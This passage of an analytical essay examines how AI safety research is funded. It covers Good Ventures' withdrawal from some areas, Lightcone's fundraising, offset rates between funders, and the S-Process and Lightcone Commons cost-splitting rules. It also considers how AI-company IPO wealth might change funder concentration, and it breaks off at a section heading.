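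The announcement did not name the areas. Berger, writing for Open Philanthropy, apologized to the affected grantees and gave research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration as one example of a new area that Good Ventures would not fund. A reader listed others, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Berger said Open Philanthropy would now need a stronger case before recommending grants that took up Good Ventures' limited attention. He expected this to improve the best opportunities left for other funders.

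Other donors replaced some of the money. The Navigation Fund, a foundation, committed to supporting insect welfare work at the think tank Rethink Priorities through 2026. The think tank also raised some money for research on digital sentience but received no long-term commitments for it.

Moskovitz said on the Effective Altruism Forum that the cuts fell where "low conviction" met the "highest pain potential", and low conviction is at least weak evidence about quality. The announcement alone would put these projects in the first row of the Bayesian table, where a rejection is not evidence about quality. Moskovitz said that his concerns included stress, attention and political influence as well as reputation. He still thought the areas were valuable in expectation, and he said that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to rely on it by default.

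One reader proposed that Good Ventures give a large endowment to an independent fund, which could support the projects Good Ventures wanted to avoid. Moskovitz had once suggested this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for the grants. A fund that supports projects Good Ventures avoids because of reputational risk therefore needs money from other donors.

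Habryka's main complaint was about how Open Philanthropy had described the change. From that description, a group working on several causes would expect to lose support only for the cause that Good Ventures had left. But Habryka said that groups associated with certain ideas or communities could no longer get Good Ventures' money for any of their work, however cost-effective it was, and he called this a blacklist. Moskovitz replied that "broad strokes" were necessary for practical reasons, which supports part of Habryka's account.

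A small fund can more easily rescue work when Good Ventures drops a topic than when it drops a whole group. Suppose Good Ventures pays a group's entire $2 million budget, and the group spends $200,000 of it on a topic Good Ventures is leaving. If Good Ventures stops funding only that topic, a small fund can rescue the work for $200,000, but if it stops funding the group, the gap is $2 million.

Habryka also believed that Good Ventures would not support AI policy work that was even slightly right of center. An Open Philanthropy employee who worked on AI policy said this was greatly exaggerated. Good Ventures did avoid some right-of-center advocacy, but Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors and had millions, perhaps tens of millions, of dollars available for them. It had found few good enough projects. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people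 who could do this work. If the employee is right, a small fund can help more by finding or starting a good group than by offering money to existing ones.

Good Ventures has since loosened these limits. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy grants case by case. A small fund that entered these areas because Good Ventures was absent can no longer assume that its grants leave Good Ventures' giving unchanged.

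### How did Lightcone replace its large funders?

Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, is the best-documented AI safety organization to lose Good Ventures' support. Besides LessWrong, it operates Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. In late 2024 Lightcone Infrastructure asked the public for $3 million to cover the next 12 months and explained what had happened to its three main funders:

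- The FTX Future Fund had collapsed. Lightcone had returned about half of the money it received from the fund and spent another 15% of it on legal fees.
- Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to support it.
- SFF still gave, but about half of its evaluators usually had to stay out of decisions on Lightcone because of personal ties. Tallinn had also helped pay for its settlement with the FTX estate, and was recovering $1.29 million by withholding half of any later grants that SFF recommended.

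Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone had a sixth of its 2022 funding left. It had already cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million. The wealthy donors Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb had helped it survive 2023 by giving $1 million each.

The appeal had raised over $2.1 million when it closed in January 2025. This was well short of the goal but just above the $2 million that Lightcone Infrastructure expected to need to avoid closing or making very large cuts. A year later, Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026, aimed for $3 million, and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. SFF offered to add 12.5 cents to each dollar donated, up to $325,000, an offset rate of −0.125.

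By June 2026, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1.46 million, though it may not have included every gift. Small donors, a few wealthy ones and SFF had kept the organization open, but on less than half its former budget, and it had twice narrowly avoided closing.

It is unclear whether the largest funder wrongly rejected good work here. Lightcone said that all its past institutional funders still considered it highly cost-effective. Eli Rose, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, was more cautious, saying he thought LessWrong had been very good for AI safety and Lightcone was a reasonable choice for donors who shared its aims. But Good Ventures left the area before Open Philanthropy decided whether to continue its support, and Rose did not know what the decision would have been.

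In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people doing promising work about what had helped them, and weighted each person's answers by the impact it expected that person to have. LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours. Rose pointed out that such surveys miss most negative effects because they select people who have benefited. The figures are also averages, while a new donor needs to know what an extra dollar would achieve. He guessed that the value of extra money fell faster at LessWrong than at many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 10, though he called this a "very made-up number". The survey is therefore good evidence for keeping LessWrong running but weaker evidence for expanding it. Rose had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects.

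Good projects can also go without money from small funds for reasons unrelated to their quality. Until at least 2024, for example, Lightcone never applied to the LTFF, because Habryka helped manage the fund.

Moskovitz did later put money into Lightcone Commons, but that round pays for other organizations' projects.

### Did AISTOF fill a gap in technical research?

AISTOF dealt with a different obstacle, the slow assessment of technical research by a large funder that liked such work. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote before its 2025 expansion that having too few grantmakers had held its program back for a year or two. The shortage was partly due to difficulty hiring people with the right technical skills.

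AISTOF began in September 2023. It had raised just over $10 million when its manager's Schmidt Sciences profile was written, and more than $30 million according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Since 2024 it has given $4.6 million to 46 projects through Manifund's platform, an average of about $100,000 each, according to Manifund's records. The fund has also joined the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended, according to the government's UK AISI.

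Coefficient Giving's later praise for AISTOF is useful evidence because it came from the funder that had been slow, but it doesn't show how good the grants were. Favaloro added that when Open Philanthropy looked for technical projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were both excellent and ready to start. He may have underestimated how many there were, since a team without enough specialists could overlook good projects. But if he was right, AISTOF had fewer strong projects to rescue than Open Philanthropy's low spending would suggest.

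To settle the question, we would need to know which of AISTOF's early grantees later received money from Open Philanthropy and what they achieved in the meantime. Nobody appears to have published this information. AISTOF's speed should be less of an advantage now that Coefficient has expanded its technical program.

### Can outside donors do 2–5 times as much good?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that it believed were 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It gave four reasons but no calculation:

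1. Good Ventures declines some outstanding opportunities.
2. Many groups need a wider range of donors, and some will accept more from Good Ventures only if others give too.
3. Other funders can correct Coefficient's blind spots.
4. The whole field has too little money.

The first two could produce a multiple of this size. If a project is outside Good Ventures' scope, the offset rate is zero, so the project itself must be worth 2 to 5 times as much per dollar as the marginal grant. That is possible because Good Ventures funds nothing in an excluded area, not even the best projects. If a 50% budget-share limit is binding, the implicit match gives a multiple of 2 for a group worth 1.5 times as much per dollar as the marginal grant, and a multiple of 5 for a group worth 3 times as much.

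The third reason supports having independent funders, but Coefficient can't recommend a project it hasn't noticed. The fourth doesn't support a multiple, because a shortage of money makes Good Ventures' marginal grants more valuable too.

The claim therefore rests on Coefficient's private judgment of particular projects that Good Ventures won't fund or can't fund alone. Coefficient knows these projects well, but it was also trying to attract donors who could give at least $250,000 a year. I think a multiple of 2 is believable for a well-chosen grant, but I'd need evidence that Coefficient hasn't published to believe 5. Neither figure applies to an average donation by a small fund. The multiple should shrink as other donors take the best opportunities or as Good Ventures widens its scope, which it did the day before the article appeared.

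### Should donors follow the large funder or avoid it?

Some donors give where Coefficient advises. Even if Good Ventures offsets the whole gift, this is a reasonable result for a donor who trusts Coefficient's judgment and has no time to investigate projects.

One donor on the Effective Altruism Forum described a rule of thumb of not funding anything that Open Philanthropy had funded. The donor was 80% confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgment on AI policy, and believed it avoided groups that openly put extinction risk first or opposed AI companies. Another reader objected that even if a funder is wrong about many things, its support isn't necessarily a sign that a project is bad. The reader thought it was more defensible to avoid such projects because they were less neglected. The donor then explained that they treated Open Philanthropy's support as only weak to moderate evidence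 against a project, and that it no longer mattered once they had looked at what the group did.

In the example with 1,000 projects, a small fund that strictly avoided projects the large funder likes would sometimes pass up better grants. If both funders judge on merit and make independent mistakes, they both like 224 strong projects and 36 weak ones. These are worth 1.79 per dollar on average, compared with 1.41 for the out-of-scope projects that the small fund likes. The small fund should choose a project that both like if it expects an offset rate below about 0.48, and an out-of-scope project if it expects a higher rate.

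Longview uses a rule between these extremes for its Emerging Challenges Fund, which pools gifts from the public. It considers how much a project would reduce catastrophic risk and whether the project would benefit from diverse funders. This directs money to groups for which it matters who funds them, whether or not the large funder supports them.

Whatever rule they follow, small funds can rescue only a little of what the largest funder leaves unfunded. The Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, less than Lightcone alone needs for a year. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year across all causes on Open Philanthropy's advice. If that is right, withdrawing just under 5% of it would leave a gap of up to $30 million. By comparison, AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF together gave about $22 million to AI safety in 2025.

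Rescued projects also need money again the following year. A fund that raises $1.5 million a year can support three groups at $500,000 each, but then has nothing for a fourth until one of them finds another donor or closes.

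## Can funders share costs without waiting for each other to pay?

According to the website of Lightcone Commons, a platform for joint grant rounds, donors to a nonprofit would rather give last and save their money for other things. Investors, by contrast, want to be first into a promising company because early money buys the most shares. When professional funders wait for each other to give, they face the giver's dilemma again. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, which announced an earlier program from the same team, calls this "donor-chicken". Meanwhile, a project can spend weeks or months not knowing whether it can start, which is especially burdensome for small experiments.

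In a joint round, the funders decide together and split the costs by a rule they know in advance. This removes much of the reason to wait, but it doesn't stop one funder's money from replacing another's.

### How does the S-Process divide the money?

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), each evaluator, called a "recommender", writes a *marginal value function* for each applicant, which gives the value of the next dollar at every level of funding. If a project needs $60,000 for a researcher and another $40,000 for an assistant, who matters less to the project, the value drops after the first $60,000. An algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, allocating some of each one's money according to these functions (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

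Suppose two recommenders, Ann and Ben, have $100,000 each, and the algorithm allocates $10,000 per turn. They see the projects like this:

- Ann thinks the first $60,000 for project X is worth 3 per dollar and the next $40,000 is worth 2. Money for project Y is worth 2.5.
- Ben thinks the first $100,000 for X is worth 3 per dollar. Money for project Z is worth 2.

On each recommender's turn, the money goes to the project where they value the next dollar most, given what it has already received from both recommenders. Ann and Ben each start by giving X $30,000. Ann then switches to Y. Ben alone gives X the next $40,000, and the rest of his money goes to Z.

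| | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $30,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Ben | $70,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |

Without Ben, Ann would have given $60,000 to X and $40,000 to Y. Ben's $70,000 raised X's budget by only $40,000 because Ann moved $30,000 of her own money from X to Y. The offset rate is therefore $30,000 / $70,000, or about 0.43.

The funder uses a similar function to set how much money each recommender controls. The S in "S-Process" stands for "simulation", because the software lets everyone see what would happen under many divisions of the money. In the second half of 2023, six recommenders advised two funders, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

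A second funder could lead the first to give less, but there is no sign of this in SFF's 2026 round. Before the April deadline, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) described a round of $20–40 million funded by Tallinn. Tallinn gave $34.10 million, which was within that range, even though Dustin Moskovitz added $29.03 million. This is only weak evidence that Tallinn didn't cut back, because we don't know what he would have given alone.

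### How does Lightcone Commons split a bill?

Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026 and built it on the ideas and software behind the S-Process. Each funder ranks the projects it wants to fund and lists how much money each should have. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to what they are giving in that round. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) gives an example in which one funder wants a project to have $100,000 and another wants it to have $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000.

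Say funder A has $10 million and wants the project to have $100,000, while funder B has $5 million and wants it to have $150,000. A pays two thirds of the first $100,000, or $66,667. B pays the other $33,333 plus the last $50,000, for a total of $83,333.

Now funder C joins with $5 million. The table shows what happens if C wants the project to have $100,000 and if C wants it to have $200,000.

| | A pays | B pays | C pays | Project receives | Offset rate on C's money |
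|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | $66,667 | $83,333 | – | $150,000 | – |
| C wants $100,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 | $150,000 | 1 |
| C wants $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | 0.5 |

If C wants the project to have $100,000, the project gains nothing from C's contribution. C's $25,000 instead frees $16,667 for A's next choices and $8,333 for B's. If C thinks A's next choices are worth 1.2 per dollar and B's are worth 0.6, each dollar C gives is worth 1.0, however good the shared project is. C adds to the project's budget only if it wants a larger budget for the project than any other funder does.

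The rule therefore leaves the offset in place but makes it visible and divides the savings in proportion to the funders' budgets. In the dispute over SFF's $200,000, Open Philanthropy made the deduction without talking to SFF and kept all the savings. In a joint round, SFF could have seen the overlap before committing its money, and the two would have shared the savings.

The rule also tends to give projects more money than the one Habryka described in 2024, under which two funders with similar budgets each pay half of what they think a project should receive in total. If one funder thinks the total should be $100,000 and the other thinks it should be $150,000, the project gets $125,000. Under Lightcone Commons, it would get the full $150,000, as long as the funder who favors the higher total doesn't run out of money first.

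Funders can let evaluators allocate their money instead of choosing projects themselves, and they split this funding in the same way. If A and B both want an evaluator to have $3 million to allocate, A provides $2 million and B provides $1 million. If C also wants that evaluator to have $3 million, C's money again only replaces money from A and B.

The same thing can happen with money for a particular topic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its rounds into tracks, such as one on AI and freedom, but in 2025 its recommenders often funded applications from other tracks, which SFF said made the distinctions between tracks less meaningful. Lightcone Commons has no tracks, but outside groups can run themed funds, such as the Ought-sponsored Epistemics Fund, alongside its rounds. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applications to that fund also enter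 the standard round. If the standard round would have supported a project anyway, a grant from the themed fund frees general money for other topics.

### Could a funder gain by misreporting its priorities?

A funder can gain by leaving a popular project off its list. In the example, C pays $25,000 toward a project that A and B would have fully funded without C. If C pretends not to want the project, it still receives $150,000, and C can spend the $25,000 on its own next choice instead of freeing that money for A and B to spend on theirs.

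The risk for C is that A and B may not want the project after all. Suppose C thinks the project is worth 1.5 per dollar, its own next choice is worth 1.0, and A's and B's next choices are worth 0.5. C's options then compare as follows:

- **A and B would fund the project anyway.** Hiding moves C's $25,000 from uses worth 0.5 to a use worth 1.0, a gain of 12,500 units of good.
- **Nobody else would fund it.** Hiding moves $100,000 from a project worth 1.5 to one worth 1.0, a loss of 50,000 units.

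C gains on average from hiding if A and B are more than 80% likely to fund the project. If C valued A's and B's next choices as highly as its own, it would have no reason to hide. Funders are therefore most tempted to hide when a project is popular and they disagree about what else to fund.

By default, all funders and evaluators on the platform can see each evaluator's list, and funders can simulate how they would split each bill. This makes a suspicious omission easier to notice, but it also lets C see which projects it can safely leave out.

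Several of the platform's rules discourage last-minute changes. When one funder changes its budget or list, all the others may respond, and the round ends only when every funder has approved its own final grants. Each funder then has two months to pay. Habryka says he will permanently bar any funder that doesn't and try to find other funders for the affected projects.

These rules prevent a funder from promising money and then waiting to see whether somebody else pays, but they don't stop a funder from leaving the project out from the start. Donor-chicken could also return within the round if two funders take turns removing a project, each hoping the other will keep it. Habryka thinks such cycles are very unlikely, and he would arrange a compromise or remove a funder if one occurred.

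Evaluators who recommend the same project split its cost, so they too are tempted to leave out popular projects and save their limited budgets for others. Habryka asks each evaluator to rank projects as if they were the only funder in the round, so that the software can adjust for other people's money. He also advises them to list more projects than their own budget would cover, since others may share the costs. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, or $20,000 on $1 million. This gives them a reason to earn funders' trust, but also to recommend projects that funders already like.

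I don't know of any evidence on how often funders or evaluators misreport. The group is small and plans to meet every three months, so a funder caught misreporting has a lot to lose. That risk probably deters obvious cases better than subtle ones, since a funder can always claim to have disliked a project.

### Could it gain by hiding its budget or paying outside the round?

A funder that brings less money to the round pays a smaller share of each bill. Suppose A brings $5 million and spends its other $5 million elsewhere. A and B now have equal budgets in the round, so without C, A's payment for the shared project falls from $66,667 to $50,000, and B's rises from $83,333 to $100,000.

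A loses nothing by this if it spends the outside money on projects that nobody else in the round wants, because it would have paid for all of those anyway. It also avoids the platform's fees on that money. These normally total 5%, or $250,000 on $5 million, although large funders pay a lower rate. The fees still apply to any grant that is part of the round, even if A sends it from its own bank account.

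A funder isn't necessarily being dishonest by bringing only part of its budget, since the rule counts only what each funder gives in that round. But the resulting split can look odd. Before the first round, Tallinn planned to give $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million. If only those two wanted a project, Tallinn would pay two thirds of its cost. If they instead split the cost in proportion to what SFF ($35 million) and Coefficient Giving ($409 million) gave to AI safety in 2025, Moskovitz would pay about 92%, or around 90% if Coefficient's money from other donors were excluded.

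A funder outside the round can also wait for it to finish. Coefficient, for example, could fully offset the round by reducing its own grant to a project by whatever the project received there. The rule for splitting costs can't prevent this, because Coefficient isn't among the round's announced funders, even though Moskovitz is.

This limits what the platform can do about the largest offsets. Four rounds of $20 million would distribute $80 million a year, compared with the $1 billion that Manifund expects from Coefficient in 2026. For the rule to cover most of the money in AI safety, Coefficient would have to put a large part of its budget into the rounds, or at least agree not to deduct the rounds' grants from its own.

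### Who pays for a project that can't wait?

Even if no funder waits for another, a project may need money before the next funding round. Lightcone Commons lets funders give a budget to "direct grantors", people who can make grants immediately. If the next round also supports the project, the money from that round first repays the direct grantor's budget.

Say a grantor gives a project $10,000, and the next round allocates it $50,000. The grantor's budget gets $10,000 back, and the project receives the other $40,000. The project still ends up with $50,000, but it gets the first $10,000 sooner. If the round allocates $6,000, all of that goes back to the grantor's budget, and the project keeps the original $10,000. If the round allocates nothing, the full $10,000 comes out of the grantor's budget.

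If participants in the round like the project enough, they deliberately offset the early grant at a rate of 1. The grantor gets the money back to use on something else, which removes the usual penalty for paying first. A grantor who finds a project others will want to fund no longer needs to hide it from them or wait for them. Habryka also encourages funders to give bigger budgets to grantors whose choices turn out well, and to repay part of a grant that nearly succeeded in the round.

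SFF makes similar early payments, called *speculation grants*. In 2025, some of these were larger than the amounts SFF's recommenders later chose for the same organizations. The excess totaled $0.59 million, less than 2% of what the round recommended. At least for these organizations, then, paying early led SFF to spend little beyond what its recommenders would have allocated.

### What did the funders plan for the first round?

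Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Funders could still join, leave or change their amounts when he published this tentative list:

| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if other funders gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5 million together |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
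| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2 million |
| Two named individuals | about $300,000 together |

Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

The funders other than Tallinn planned to give about $14.3 million, more than the $10 million his condition required. Without Moskovitz, they would have given $9.3 million, $700,000 too little unless the anonymous donors gave more than their minimum. No other single funder on the list could have caused the condition to fail by leaving.

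How much money Moskovitz's $5 million brought in depends on how strictly Tallinn meant his condition. If Tallinn would have given nothing unless the others reached $10 million, Moskovitz's gift brought in Tallinn's whole $10 million, an offset rate of −2. If Tallinn would have matched the others dollar for dollar up to $10 million, he would have given $9.3 million without Moskovitz, so the gift brought in only $700,000, an offset rate of −0.14. Habryka's wording suggests the stricter version.

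In either case, Tallinn would probably have spent the money on something else, perhaps through SFF. His condition may have determined which evaluators allocated $10 million without changing how much the field received. It also partly protected him from funding the platform almost alone.

The recommendations were due around 23 October 2026. Lightcone Commons has since settled the grants and published a report on the round.

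Researchers could estimate the offset rates from the records behind the grants, but not from a list of grants alone. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, funders can choose to publish their grants, and evaluators can publish their lists along with how much of each recommendation was funded. With every list and budget, researchers could remove one funder, rerun the algorithm and see what the others would have paid, which they can't do with grant databases. The calculation would still miss offsets by funders outside the round, and it would assume that the lists would have been the same without that funder.

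### Why do matching pledges get no special treatment?

SFF sometimes makes part of a grant depend on what the recipient raises from others, as it did for FAR.AI and Lightcone. Lightcone Commons has no separate system for such matching pledges. Applicants can still say they want one, and evaluators treat this like any other evidence, deciding whether a pledge would make the grant more cost-effective.

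Habryka gave little explanation beyond wanting to remove special code and finding the idea of applying for a matching grant "a bit confusing". A commenter who had received a matching pledge from SFF gave a better reason. As they understood it, SFF's method multiplied a project's estimated value to account for the match, even though much of the matching money would have arrived anyway.

Doubling a project's value to account for matching funds could mislead. Suppose a project does 1.2 units of good per dollar, and SFF pledges it $100,000 on the condition that it raises another $100,000. Doubling its value to 2.4 ranks it above a project worth 2.0. But if other donors would have given $80,000 without the pledge, the pledge brings in only $20,000 more from them. The project then gains $120,000, which does 144,000 units of good, or 1.44 for each dollar SFF gives. If the extra $20,000 would otherwise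 have gone to uses worth 1.0 per dollar, the net figure is 1.24. Both figures are below 2.0, so the other project is the better choice.

The pledge to FAR.AI may have had this problem, because the group raised so much from other funders in 2025 that it could have met the condition with donations it would have received anyway. To find out, we would need to know which donations SFF counted and whether the pledge persuaded any of those donors to give more. A pledge is more likely to bring in new money when a group has to ask many small donors and can tell them that their gifts will release the pledged money.

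Joint rounds also create a problem because the same donor can now give through several channels. The commenter pointed out that it would be strange if a grant from Coefficient matched Moskovitz's money on Lightcone Commons, or if SFF's money matched Tallinn's. A group could appear to have persuaded two funders when the money on both sides came from one person. Habryka replied that if applicants asked for matching grants, the platform could pay them only in matching amounts. That would enforce the matching condition, but an evaluator would still have to find out whose money had met it.

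## Will wealth from AI companies end the dominance of one funder?

Owners and employees of AI companies have promised charity far more money than AI safety has ever received. If even a small part of it reaches AI safety through donors who decide for themselves, Coefficient Giving will no longer supply most of the field's money. But most of the promised money is still in shares, much of it will go to other causes, and some of the new donors may follow Coefficient's advice.

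### How does a share become a grant?

A promise of shares goes through three stages before a research group can spend it:

1. A shareholder pledges to give shares away. The pledge is worth whatever the shares are worth that day.
2. The shareholder transfers the shares, or cash from selling them, to a charity, a foundation or a *donor-advised fund*. This is an account at a charity. The donor gets a tax deduction immediately but can recommend grants years later.
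3. The foundation or fund makes a grant to the group.

The largest pledges come from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The value of that one promise rose more than fivefold during 2026:

| Date | Basis for the estimate | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| January | $3.7 billion per co-founder | $20.7 billion |
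| March | Company valued at $380 billion | $37.8 billion |
| After May | $15.5 billion per co-founder | $86.8 billion |
| November | Share price of $83 | $112 billion |

The first value is 80% of the wealth that Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. The others come, in order, from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

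Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. Almost none of the money raised went to people who might donate it. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares, worth about $2 billion.

The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That drop cut the value of the co-founders' pledge by about $31 billion, roughly 55 times what all the funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025.

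Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had also announced it was moving toward an IPO. OpenAI does not appear to have listed its shares yet.

### What have employees and the companies promised?

Anthropic's employees can pledge shares to charities they choose, and the company adds shares of its own. About half of employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays estimates by the news site TechCrunch.

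When Anthropic matches an employee's gift three to one, the offset rate on that gift is −3. When Open Philanthropy matched gifts to the LTFF, it probably used money that would otherwise have paid for other longtermist grants. Anthropic matches with shares that would otherwise have benefited its shareholders, so its match probably adds much more to charity as a whole.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a company it would wholly own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. The board could add another 2% of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Anthropic says that, together with the pledges and the match, about 20% of its shares will serve public purposes.

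The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so its giving doesn't depend on anyone keeping a personal promise. In September 2025, OpenAI's chair said the nonprofit's planned stake would be worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which is 0.25% of $100 billion.

The next table shows each stage separately. TechCrunch's estimates for Anthropic's employees, match and fund use a share price of about $95, while the co-founders' figure uses $83.

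| Source of money | Pledged or set aside | Transferred | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | No public total | No public total |
| Anthropic's employees | About $23 billion | No public total | No public total |
| Anthropic's match | About $53 billion | No public total | No public total |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | Anthropic keeps ownership of the fund | No known AI safety grants |
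| OpenAI Foundation | Does not depend on a pledge | Planned stake of over $100 billion | $250 million expected for AI safety in 2026 |

Some money has moved. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* notes that Anthropic excludes "non-cash charitable contributions" from its adjusted profit for the third quarter of 2026. This suggests that the company has already recorded some gifts of shares. UA.News reports a $50 million donation to the city of San Francisco, which did not come from the Public Benefit Fund. But shares that employees have moved into donor-advised funds may stay there for years before any group receives a grant.

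### When can shareholders sell?

Anthropic employees had two chances to sell shares before the IPO. In 2025 the company bought back up to 20% of each eligible person's shares, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 it let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion in shares. The recent growth in donations may therefore already include some Anthropic money.

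After an IPO, a *lock-up* stops insiders from selling all their shares at once. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most will have to schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many 60 days ahead.

The prospectus allowed insiders to sell up to about 1.6 billion shares in the first 76 days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Many more shares unlock after the annual results in early 2027, and again after the next quarter's results. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders, who have made the largest pledge, can't sell most of theirs for 365 days, until November 2027.

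A research group that needs money in January 2027 therefore can't rely on most of this wealth. It may have a better chance of getting funding from an employee who sold shares in one of the earlier rounds.

### How much might donors give each year?

In a May 2026 blog post, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the AI boom would add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to intended giving in the United States. KSL calls her calculation "napkin math". It is based on the valuations of leading US AI companies, so it depends on those valuations holding. It also estimates what people plan to give, which may differ from what they actually give.

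Any annual figure also depends on how fast donors spend. The Economist estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI IPOs could unlock $430 billion for charity. If that money didn't grow, it would last nearly 12 years at $37 billion a year, or about four years at $100 billion. If donors spent 5% a year, roughly the minimum US law sets for most private foundations, they would give $21.5 billion, well below Ransohoff's lower figure.

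Nobody appears to have published a careful estimate of how much of this wealth will reach AI safety, but there are a few clues about employees' preferences. TechCrunch's interviews suggest money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with the effective altruism movement. Spear's cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees who have promised 10% of their wealth to causes the movement favors. That number is equal to about 1% of a workforce of 5,300, although employees with early shares may control a much larger part of the money.

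Manifund's figures imply that philanthropists will give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient. The table adds different fractions of Ransohoff's $37 billion to that total and holds all other giving constant.

| AI safety's share of the new money | New money for AI safety | Coefficient's share if new donors decide alone | Coefficient's share if half the new money follows its advice |
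|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 million | 45% | 53% |
| 5% | $1.85 billion | 27% | 52% |
| 10% | $3.7 billion | 18% | 51% |

If the new donors gave 5% to AI safety, they would double the field's budget. Coefficient would still influence about half of the larger budget if half the new money followed its advice.

### Do more donors mean more independent decisions?

The *effective number of funders* is one measure of concentration. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the money. With four equal funders, it is 4. If one of them has nearly all the money, it is close to 1.

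Suppose four funders have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the money. The squares of their shares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, so the effective number of funders is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. If the largest funder's adviser also guides another funder, we should add the two funders' shares together before squaring them, because their grants reflect one set of judgments.

| Who makes the decisions | Shares | Effective number |
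|---|---|---|
| Four separate funders | 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 2.4 |
| The adviser also guides a 10% funder | 70%, 20%, 10% | 1.9 |
| The adviser also guides the 20% funder | 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.5 |

Suppose 50 employees of AI companies start donating equal amounts and together double the field's budget. If each decides alone, the effective number rises from 2.4 to about 9. If all 50 follow the largest funder's adviser, it falls to 1.5.

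By Manifund's figures, the effective number of funders was about 1.8 in 2025 and will be about 3 in 2026. Coefficient and the donors it advises count as one funder in those figures, but all the other listed funders count as independent of it and of each other.

Coefficient already advises more than 20 significant AI safety donors, and in 2025 it directed over $200 million across all its causes from donors other than Good Ventures. It has organized its work into cause-specific funds that outside donors can join. A new donor with a demanding job and no grantmaking experience has good reason to use Coefficient's advice or funds.

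Donors who follow Coefficient's advice don't always repeat Good Ventures' decisions, since Coefficient also recommends projects that Good Ventures won't fund. Donors who fund those projects widen the range of work that receives money. But if Coefficient judges a project to be bad, the project may lose Good Ventures and more than 20 other possible donors at once.

Advice also makes offsets harder to see. Say Coefficient wants a group to have $2 million and a small fund gives it $200,000. Coefficient could recommend that Good Ventures give $200,000 less, or that another donor do so. In the second case, the group's records might show no change in Good Ventures' grant, although the offset rate was still 1.

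Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects his organization to grow but not to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". New donors have other advisers to choose from. Transformer lists Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project, and donors can also use Lightcone Commons' joint rounds or the Transformative AI Fund. These channels would spread decisions more widely if their advisers reached different conclusions, but would help less if the same few people supplied most of the opinions.

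The Public Benefit Fund's managers needn't follow Coefficient, but Anthropic owns the fund. If it gave $2 billion a year to AI safety, Anthropic could replace Coefficient as the field's dominant funder.

### What if every donor owns the same shares?

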